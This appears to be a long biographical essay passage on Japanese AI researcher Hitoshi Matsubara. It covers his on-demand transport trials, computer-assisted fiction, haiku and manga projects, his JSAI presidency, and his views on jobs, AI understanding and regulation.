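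Earlier simulations had shown that a few on-demand vehicles in a city do worse than the buses and taxis they replace. The benefits appear only when there are many, so it was hard to start small. The researchers suggested putting a tablet in every bus and taxi, switching the whole city to SAVS for a day, and switching back the next. However, Japanese law strictly separates buses from taxis, so a service that combined them could not legally operate. For the trials, the researchers had to charter vehicles and let people ride for free. Some women also did not want to share a small taxi with drunken men, and some passengers got off far from home so that nobody would learn where they lived.

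### Mirai Share and other companies

Mirai Share, the company that grew out of this work, was founded on 21 July 2016. Its March 2022 company profile lists both Matsubara and Nakashima as chairman, while Wataru Matsudate was the representative director. The company had six employees according to *はばたく中小企業・小規模事業者300社／商店街30選* (2021), a collection of promising businesses from Japan's trade ministry, METI. The Ministry of the Environment describes trials of the company's system in Sakaiminato in 2017, mainly for foreign tourists, and in Yokohama in 2018 with the phone company NTT Docomo.

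Hakodate itself tried a paid version from October 2024 to February 2025. According to the city's report, two vehicles served 11 neighborhoods on and around the slopes of Mount Hakodate, for 300 yen a ride. The city was short of bus drivers and wanted to know whether it could use vehicles that don't require a bus driver's license. The trial was much smaller than the researchers had hoped for, since they had wanted to replace a whole city's public transport.

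Matsubara has had other business ties. The page on his laboratory at the University of Tokyo mentions "several start-up companies" but doesn't name them.

### The Whimsical A.I. Project

In September 2012 Matsubara launched a project to have a computer write fiction like that of Shinichi Hoshi, who wrote more than 1,000 very short stories, many of them science fiction. In *What "Creation" Means in an Era Where AI Writes Novels* (Matsubara, Matayoshi and Yoshizaki, 2016), a conversation with a novelist and an advertising executive, he says the idea came from Hoshi's daughter Marina, who told him that her father would have used a computer to write if he had still been alive. The project's name, "The Whimsical A.I. Project: I'm a Writer", plays on the titles of two Hoshi stories.

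Hoshi was also a practical choice. *An attempt at automatic composition of Shin'ichi Hoshi-like short short stories* (Matsubara, Sato and colleagues, 2013) points out that his stories have a clear structure and a punchline, that he wrote about his own methods, and that his heirs were willing to supply electronic copies of his work.

The project began from the hypothesis that originality comes from "random generation", which Matsubara describes in the 2017 interview as coming up with all sorts of options and choosing the best. One of Hoshi's disciples described a technique of this kind, in which the writer lists pairs of words from old stories in two columns, then slides one column along to make new pairs. If a new pair looks interesting, the writer bases a story on it. Computers should be good at making random pairs, since people who try to be random tend to fall into habits.

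Choosing good stories is much harder. Matsubara says that to write a novel, a program has to produce natural sentences, make up a story, and judge whether the result is interesting. In 2017 his team had achieved only the first. They planned to have the program score its own plots for "Hoshi-ness", as he explains in *Can AI Enjoy Novels?* (2016), the second half of the same conversation. But he had conceded in *Some considerations on Shin-ichi Hoshi style of short-short stories* (2014) that nobody knows exactly what the Hoshi style is.

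### How the program wrote

Satoshi Sato, a computer scientist at Nagoya University, was responsible for the sentences. Sato (2016) describes his text generator, GhostWriter, in *A Challenge to the Third Hoshi Shinichi Award*. He and his students first wrote a sample story by hand, divided it into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and wrote rules for reassembling them. At first, the program could produce only that story. They then added alternative rules and sentences, along with small programs that kept the choices consistent. For example, the program picks one of five kinds of weather for the opening. If it picks hot weather and the owner of the room is at home, the air conditioner is on in the story. Another component adds the correct Japanese particles and verb endings.

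One of the two stories they made this way, "The Day a Computer Writes a Novel", has three episodes with the same plot, in which a dissatisfied AI starts writing a novel and becomes absorbed in it. In an episode that Sato (2016) reprints in *Can Computer Write a Novel?*, a home computer is bored because its owner, Yoko, no longer talks to it. Its novel is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

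The rules allowed more than a million versions of the story, but they all had almost the same contents, according to the project's own text for the exhibition DC EXPO. People wrote the plot, the rules and the pieces of text, which took about a month per story. The program chose among the pieces and assembled them. People then picked one version and submitted it unchanged. Matsubara estimated that humans did about 80% of the work and the AI 20%.

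The project therefore didn't really test his hypothesis about creativity. The program made random choices, but only among options people had prepared, and people did the selecting.

### The Hoshi Shinichi Award

The team entered both stories in the third Hoshi Shinichi Award, which is sponsored by the Nikkei newspaper and accepts entries from non-humans. Of the 2,561 entries, 11 had been written with some help from computers. In March 2016 it became known that a computer-assisted story had passed the first of four rounds of screening, in which the judges did not know who had written the entries.

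Sato reports only that one of four entries passed. Two were his and two came from another team, whose programs play Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the secret werewolves among them. In *Yet Another Short-Short AI Project*, Toriumi and Osawa (2016) write that at least one of the four passed, and that it was unclear whether it was one of theirs. Most accounts assume that it was one of Sato's. Shinichi Hoshi's official website credits Matsubara's team, and Matsubara speaks of the success as his team's own.

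The Werewolf team had divided the work the other way round. Its programs played 10,000 games against each other, and software narrowed these down to 166 with suitably dramatic events. People then picked two of the games and wrote the stories themselves. So if the successful entry was Sato's, a program had assembled the text for a plot that people had devised, but if it was the Werewolf team's, a program had supplied the plot and people had written every sentence.

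The press simplified the story in headlines such as Smithsonian magazine's *An AI-Written Novella Almost Won a Literary Prize* and Futurism's *An AI Written Novel Has Passed Literary Prize Screening*, though both publications reported in the articles themselves that people had helped. By the end of March, Sato had counted coverage on 10 television programs, in 9 newspapers and on 136 websites.

The claim that the story "almost won" was wrong, because it still had three more rounds to survive. Sato called winning a prize a distant dream. Professional novelists at the team's public meeting gave the work about 60 out of 100. One said that such short stories had little chance of getting through the screening. Sato's ran to just over 2,000 characters, and the limit was 10,000. Sato also pointed out that even a winning story would not show that a program wrote as well as people, because the judges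 see one story and a random generator can produce a good one by chance.

His own, more modest aim was to produce text that readers would not recognize as a computer's work. He concluded from comments at the meeting that he had succeeded, but the people who commented already knew how he had made the stories. The anonymous screening would be better evidence, if the entry that passed was his.

GhostWriter is now part of the history of AI. In 2026 a language model can invent the plot and write the prose of a complete short story from a one-sentence request, then revise it when asked. It can also write much longer fiction, though keeping a long story fresh and consistent is harder.

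### Haiku and manga

Matsubara also took part in AI Issa, a project to have a computer write haiku, named after Kobayashi Issa, one of Japan's best-known haiku poets. Haiku suits his idea of random generation better than prose does because its pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables greatly limits the number of possible combinations. Someone still has to find the striking results, which he says in the 2016 conversation are about one in a thousand when a computer combines words from famous poems.

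His next project, TEZUKA2020, set out to make a manga that Osamu Tezuka might have drawn if he had still been alive. Tezuka had created Astro Boy, the robot that made Matsubara want to be an engineer. In his 2025 lecture, Matsubara explains that Tezuka's company took part, which avoided copyright problems. The team gave the computer story material from Astro Boy and other works, and it generated ideas for the new manga, *Paidon*. He estimates that AI contributed only about 10%, because generative AI was not yet available.

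TEZUKA2023 produced a new episode of *Black Jack*, Tezuka's series about an unlicensed surgeon. This time the team used generative AI, and Matsubara puts its share at about 30%. He doesn't explain how he arrived at either figure, and such a share would be hard to measure. The figures probably reflect his impression that AI had become considerably more useful in three years, while people still did most of the work.

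### Tokyo and Kyoto

Matsubara brought most of these interests with him when he returned to the University of Tokyo in 2020. He belonged to its research center for next-generation intelligence and ran a laboratory for AI and game informatics. According to its page, the laboratory's work ranged from the nature of intelligence to public transport, but it was concentrating on getting computers to create art, in order to explore human creativity. He was still a specially appointed professor in Hakodate in March 2022.

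At Kyoto Tachibana University he has taken on more responsibility for teaching and administration. He was dean of the Faculty of Engineering by June 2026, according to Washinmura's *AI Future Talks* (2026), which reproduces a press release about an interview with him. The university opened several new departments that April and marked the occasion with public lectures at Kiyomizu-dera, a hillside temple in Kyoto, where he joined a discussion about creating culture and carrying on tradition. The other speakers included a priest from the temple and the head of the company behind Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer.

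Matsubara teaches the introductory course in one of the new departments, robotics. On 28 April 2026 he had Yoichiro Miyake, a specialist in AI for video games, give a guest lecture to about 70 people, most of them first-year students. Washinmura's *Kyoto Tachibana University Hosts Special Lecture by Game AI Pioneer Yoichiro Miyake* (2026) reports that Miyake compared designing a game character with designing a robot's brain, and that the students asked him how to give an AI character a personality.

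## What did he do as president of JSAI, and what does he say about AI?

Matsubara was the 15th president of JSAI, from 13 June 2014 to 24 June 2016, according to its published list of past presidents. The post was unpaid, and he had spent the previous two years as a vice-president. The society was starting to grow quickly. Membership had shrunk by an average of 2% a year for 20 years before it began to rise, according to JSAI's *2014年定時社員総会(第29回)* (2014), the papers for the meeting at which he took over. In January 2015 the society ran short of copies of its journal and stopped admitting new members until the next financial year, according to JSAI's *2015年定時社員総会(第30回)* (2015). The later figures below come from JSAI's *2016年定時社員総会(第31回)* (2016) and *2017年定時社員総会(第32回)* (2017).

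| Year to the end of March | Regular and student members | Supporting organizations | People at the annual conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,904 | 28 | 1,006 |
| 2015 | 3,188 | 40 | 1,005 |
| 2016 | 3,792 | 67 | 1,169 |
| 2017 | 4,421 | 132 | 1,605 |

The growth began before Matsubara's term and continued after it, so he can't take much of the credit, and the AI boom is a better explanation.

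The 2015 conference took place at his university in Hakodate from 30 May to 2 June and included 664 presentations. The board had chosen the city in 2013, under his predecessor, and Seiji Yamada, who later succeeded him as president, chaired the event. Matsubara gave the keynote, sat on a panel about setting up AI research centers, and organized a public game of go between the professional Miori Shimosaka and the program Zen. In the same financial year, JSAI started study groups on medical AI, web science and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.

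JSAI also awarded two research grants a year. One went to Matsubara's fiction project while he was vice-president. In his first year as president, the grants went to the Werewolf project and to Nakashima's work on the interface for on-demand vehicles. A vice-president other than Matsubara chaired the screening committee both times, but the overlap suggests that a small circle of people ran Japanese AI research.

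### The journal cover and the ethics committee

In January 2014, five months before Matsubara became president, JSAI renamed its journal and redesigned the cover to attract more readers. The new cover showed a robot in the form of a young woman, with a broom in her hand and a cable in her back. Critics called it sexist because it linked women with housework and servitude. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, was the journal's editor. Matsubara was on the board, but he was responsible for awards. The board saw the cover in December 2013 and discussed how to respond the following month. The journal published a feature on the arguments in March 2014. In January 2015, when Matsubara was president, an article looked back on the dispute and introduced another new cover.

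The board voted to revive JSAI's ethics committee on 23 May 2014, three weeks before Matsubara became president. According to the society's papers, the committee chair passed from him to Matsuo, who was choosing the members by September. The committee's task was to discuss how AI and society affect each other. Most members were AI researchers, but they also included the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase and Makoto Shiono, from a management consultancy. The committee held public debates at the 2015 and 2016 conferences, and Matsubara was on neither panel.

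JSAI published its ethical guidelines in February 2017, eight months after he stepped down. Under the first eight articles, members should contribute to humanity, obey the law, respect privacy, be fair, keep AI safe and under control, act with integrity, take responsibility for the effects of their work, and communicate with the public. Under the ninth and last article, AI itself must follow the same rules as the members if it is to become a member of society or something like one.

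In practice, the ninth article was a demand on designers, since no program in 2017 could understand a rule, let alone take responsibility for breaking one. The article looks less strange in 2026, when a language model can read it and discuss how it applies to a particular case, though that doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Matsubara's known part in this was modest. He was president of the society during the committee's first two years, while Matsuo and the other members did the work.

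### Lessons from shogi

In the Hakodate keynote, Matsubara used shogi to predict how people would react as AI caught up with them in other fields. His first lesson was that people hate to lose. When programs beat professionals, angry readers flooded the losers' blogs, and people who didn't follow shogi joined in. More people also began to say that shogi had little to do with real intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect, in which people stop thinking that something takes intelligence once a computer can do it.

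Another lesson was that experts may avoid being compared with computers. The best human Othello player did not face a computer until 1997, and by then the program was so strong that it won easily. Matsubara thought the top shogi players might avoid playing computers at all until everyone realized that the computers had overtaken them. He expected people in other professions to avoid the comparison too. He turned out to be wrong about shogi, since the Meijin played a computer in 2017 and lost.

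He preferred "advanced shogi", in which each side is a person and a program working together. He expected such pairs to beat both people and programs playing alone, and said people and programs ought to cooperate. But in the same talk he predicted that within five or six years no human would be able to beat the programs. The human partner affects the game only by overruling the program, which will usually be a mistake once the program's judgment is much better. His forecast therefore implies that the pair's advantage would not last long.

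He returned to the comparison in 2025, when he told Ministry of Finance staff that the angry arguments about generative AI on social media were partly unavoidable in a period of transition. He said people naturally feel threatened when something else can do the work they care about, and they need time. In the same lecture, he said that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, collected text without asking or paying the copyright holders. Writers who are angry about that have a complaint about property, which time alone won't settle.

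Shogi is also an unusually favorable example. Fans pay to watch people play, so professionals can earn a living even though a phone can beat them. Accountants couldn't rely on this kind of income, since few people would pay to watch them work.

### Decisions and jobs

Matsubara discussed AI's effect on work in the interview in Japan SPOTLIGHT's July/August 2016 issue, which still called him president. He said that AI would take over routine work first and then work that involves making decisions. He reasoned that if shogi and go are complicated enough to serve as a yardstick, AI would largely replace people in many jobs of similar complexity.

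Yet he saw no need to worry about job losses, because he expected the content of jobs to change instead. Japanese station staff used to clip tickets by hand. Automatic gates now do that, but stations still have staff. He also pointed out that computers had created work for programmers and engineers, and that higher productivity would help a country with a falling population. He did worry about people who couldn't keep up, because he thought nobody could earn a salary at 60 with what they learned at 20. He also warned that inequality could grow unless the benefits of AI were spread widely.

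The station example offers limited reassurance because it shows that an occupation can survive the loss of one task, but not how many people still work in it. The ticket gate could do only one task, which left other work for the staff. A technology that keeps learning new tasks may also take over the work that staff move to. His own comparison with shogi supports this possibility, and he doesn't explain why the station example should outweigh it.

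He made one firm exception, for kindergarten and elementary school teachers, who he said must always be human because their job is to help children develop good personalities, whereas universities train experts. He thought AI would improve university teaching by using frequent short tests to find out what each student needed, instead of aiming at the average student. But by 2025 he was saying that generative AI could perfectly complete the programming exercises he gave students two weeks to do, so a correct answer no longer told him what a student had learned.

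He was more cautious about public decisions. In 2016 he said that a computer could learn from data on human behavior and reach a "singularity" at which it made better decisions on social issues than people do. This use of "singularity" is narrower than usual, as the word generally means a point after which change becomes too fast or strange to predict. He treated whether people could leave matters such as economic policy to the computer as a separate question.

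The distinction between deciding well and having the right to decide is sound, but it leaves two problems. One is that people disagree about what an economic policy should achieve, as they don't about what counts as winning at shogi, so it isn't clear how to judge whether the computer's decisions would be better. The other is that people may never openly face his second question, because an official who finds that the program is usually right will overrule it less and less, until the official's approval is a formality. Matsubara had noticed a similar change in private life. He told the magazine that everyday decisions increasingly depended on AI, and he expected the dependence to grow.

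### Does AI understand anything?

In 2025 Matsubara told his audience at the ministry that generative AI doesn't understand what its sentences mean at all. He said researchers could be certain of this because they know how the algorithm works. The program calculates which word is most likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the text ends. At the time, most recent articles named Shigeru Ishiba as Japan's prime minister, so a program would usually answer "Ishiba" when asked who was prime minister. But older articles named Fumio Kishida, so it would sometimes answer "Kishida". Matsubara concluded that developers could reduce such mistakes but never eliminate them.

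The best-known argument for this kind of view is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent, but the person doesn't understand them. The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the question is whether the whole system understands.

Matsubara's certainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of his lecture. He says that AI researchers all knew about the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, but none of them believed it would produce such fluent language. He also says that people can't fully trace how a deep learning system reaches an answer. Someone can therefore know the procedure for choosing the next word without knowing what happens inside the network at that step. His description of the procedure isn't entirely reliable either.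 He says that ChatGPT translates a Japanese question into English, works on it, and translates the answer back, but the model processes Japanese text directly.

He also has a test for intelligence that doesn't depend on the algorithm. He says nobody can define intelligence, because it includes too many abilities to list. But if someone built a robot like Astro Boy, and everyone who dealt with it accepted that it was as intelligent as a person, whatever it could do would count as intelligence. People could then study intelligence objectively, because it would exist outside a human being. He asks how far this could go in the titles of two of his books, *鉄腕アトムは実現できるか* ("Can Astro Boy be realized?") and *AIに心は宿るのか* ("Can a mind dwell in AI?", 2018).

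This test judges intelligence by behavior. If that is right, the fact that a program predicts words doesn't rule out intelligence, just as the firing of neurons doesn't rule it out in people. Matsubara could reply that a machine might be intelligent without understanding anything, but he would then need a test for understanding, which he doesn't offer.

Exams used to look like a reasonable test of understanding. Yoshinobu Kano, who edits JSAI's research journal, worked on a project to get a computer through the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. In his 2026 address on the JSAI site, he recalls that the hardest part was getting the machine to read and understand the questions. Matsubara reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek had both reached the pass mark in all the university's second-stage exams that year. Denying that these models understood anything, without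 saying what would count as understanding, is close to the AI effect he had described in Hakodate.

Some of the other limits he gave in 2025 have not held up well:

- He said that AI couldn't pass Japan's bar exam, probably because Western models knew too little Japanese law. Kano writes that systems in an annual contest on bar exam questions are now approaching the maximum score, at least on the multiple-choice section.
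- He said that AI does standard work well but has trouble matching the best people, because there are few examples of top-level work to learn from. By late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best specialists for decades. He had already given the reason for doubting this limit in 2015, when he explained that shogi programs could go on improving by learning from games against each other.
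- He said that human experts were still often better at problems with unclear rules and no fixed limits. This has lasted better, since a mathematical proof is either valid or not, and much of what people do at work has no such check.

In 2016 he had made the bolder prediction that AI would eventually understand literature better than people do. This is consistent with what he said in 2025, which was about existing systems, and it means he sees no permanent barrier to AI understanding literature.

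### Rules for AI

Matsubara thinks people should treat generative AI as they have treated cars. Once people saw how useful cars were, many companies copied them, and he thinks no regulation could have prevented it. Japanese craftsmen likewise learned to make guns by studying an imported one. Since developers can reproduce generative AI in the same way, he considers a ban pointless. When cars were new, there were no driving licenses or speed limits, and society made the rules gradually. Cars still kill people, but society has weighed the benefits against the harm and kept using them.

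Matsubara calls the Model T Ford the world's first car, but Karl Benz patented one in 1886, 22 years before the Model T. Britain had already limited the speed of steam vehicles on its roads in the 1860s. So some rules came before cars became popular, although they didn't prevent it.

A more serious objection comes from researchers who favor limits on advanced AI, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the scientist whom Matsubara credits with developing deep learning. They want governments to be able to restrict or halt work on only the most powerful systems if developers can't show that those systems are safe. A car crash harms a few people, and everyone else can learn from it. But if people lost control of a system much more capable than themselves, they might not get the chance to write a better rule afterwards. In his lecture, Matsubara discusses mistakes, misuse, leaks of confidential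 information and the danger that people will think less, but not the possibility of losing control.

He has a stronger case on whether such limits could work, since any country that stopped developing AI would have to worry about the others. In 2016 he ranked the United States first in AI and put Japan about 30 years behind it, at the head of a second group that included Europe. He placed China and South Korea in a third group that was catching up. By 2025 he was explaining how Japan was trying to follow the methods of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had produced a powerful model cheaply and let others use it.

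But DeepSeek is only partly an example of technology that nobody can contain. Matsubara says that its developers made clever use of distillation, training a model on the output of another, usually stronger one. Developers who rely on distillation need someone else to build the stronger model first, so limiting the leading developers would also slow their followers. He also says that OpenAI buys expensive processors from Nvidia. Governments can control chip sales more easily than the spread of an idea. His argument works well against banning existing chatbots but is less convincing against limits on systems that nobody has built yet.

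### "Human plus smartphone"

He ended the 2025 lecture by suggesting that people update their idea of what a human being is. They already rely on their smartphones to remember phone numbers and write difficult characters, and on restaurant sites to choose where they eat on business trips. He admitted that they may think less as a result. But a person with a phone can do more than one without, so he proposed accepting the change and regarding the human being of the future as "human plus smartphone", or human plus whatever replaces it.

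The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him and trusts it automatically. A phone's contact list meets the same conditions fairly easily.

Matsubara advises people to put a doubtful question to several generative AI systems and to think again if the answers differ. He also checks the English that AI writes for his own emails. Using AI this way treats it as a sensible person would treat an adviser, rather than as part of one's own memory. Comparing answers won't always reveal a mistake, because systems that have learned from much the same text can make the same one.

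When people do better with a device, it can also be hard to see that they have become worse without it. Habu has noticed this in shogi players who prepare with AI. Those players may lose a game as a result, but someone who has handed over much of their judgment also depends on the company that runs the system, which can change it, raise its price or switch it off.
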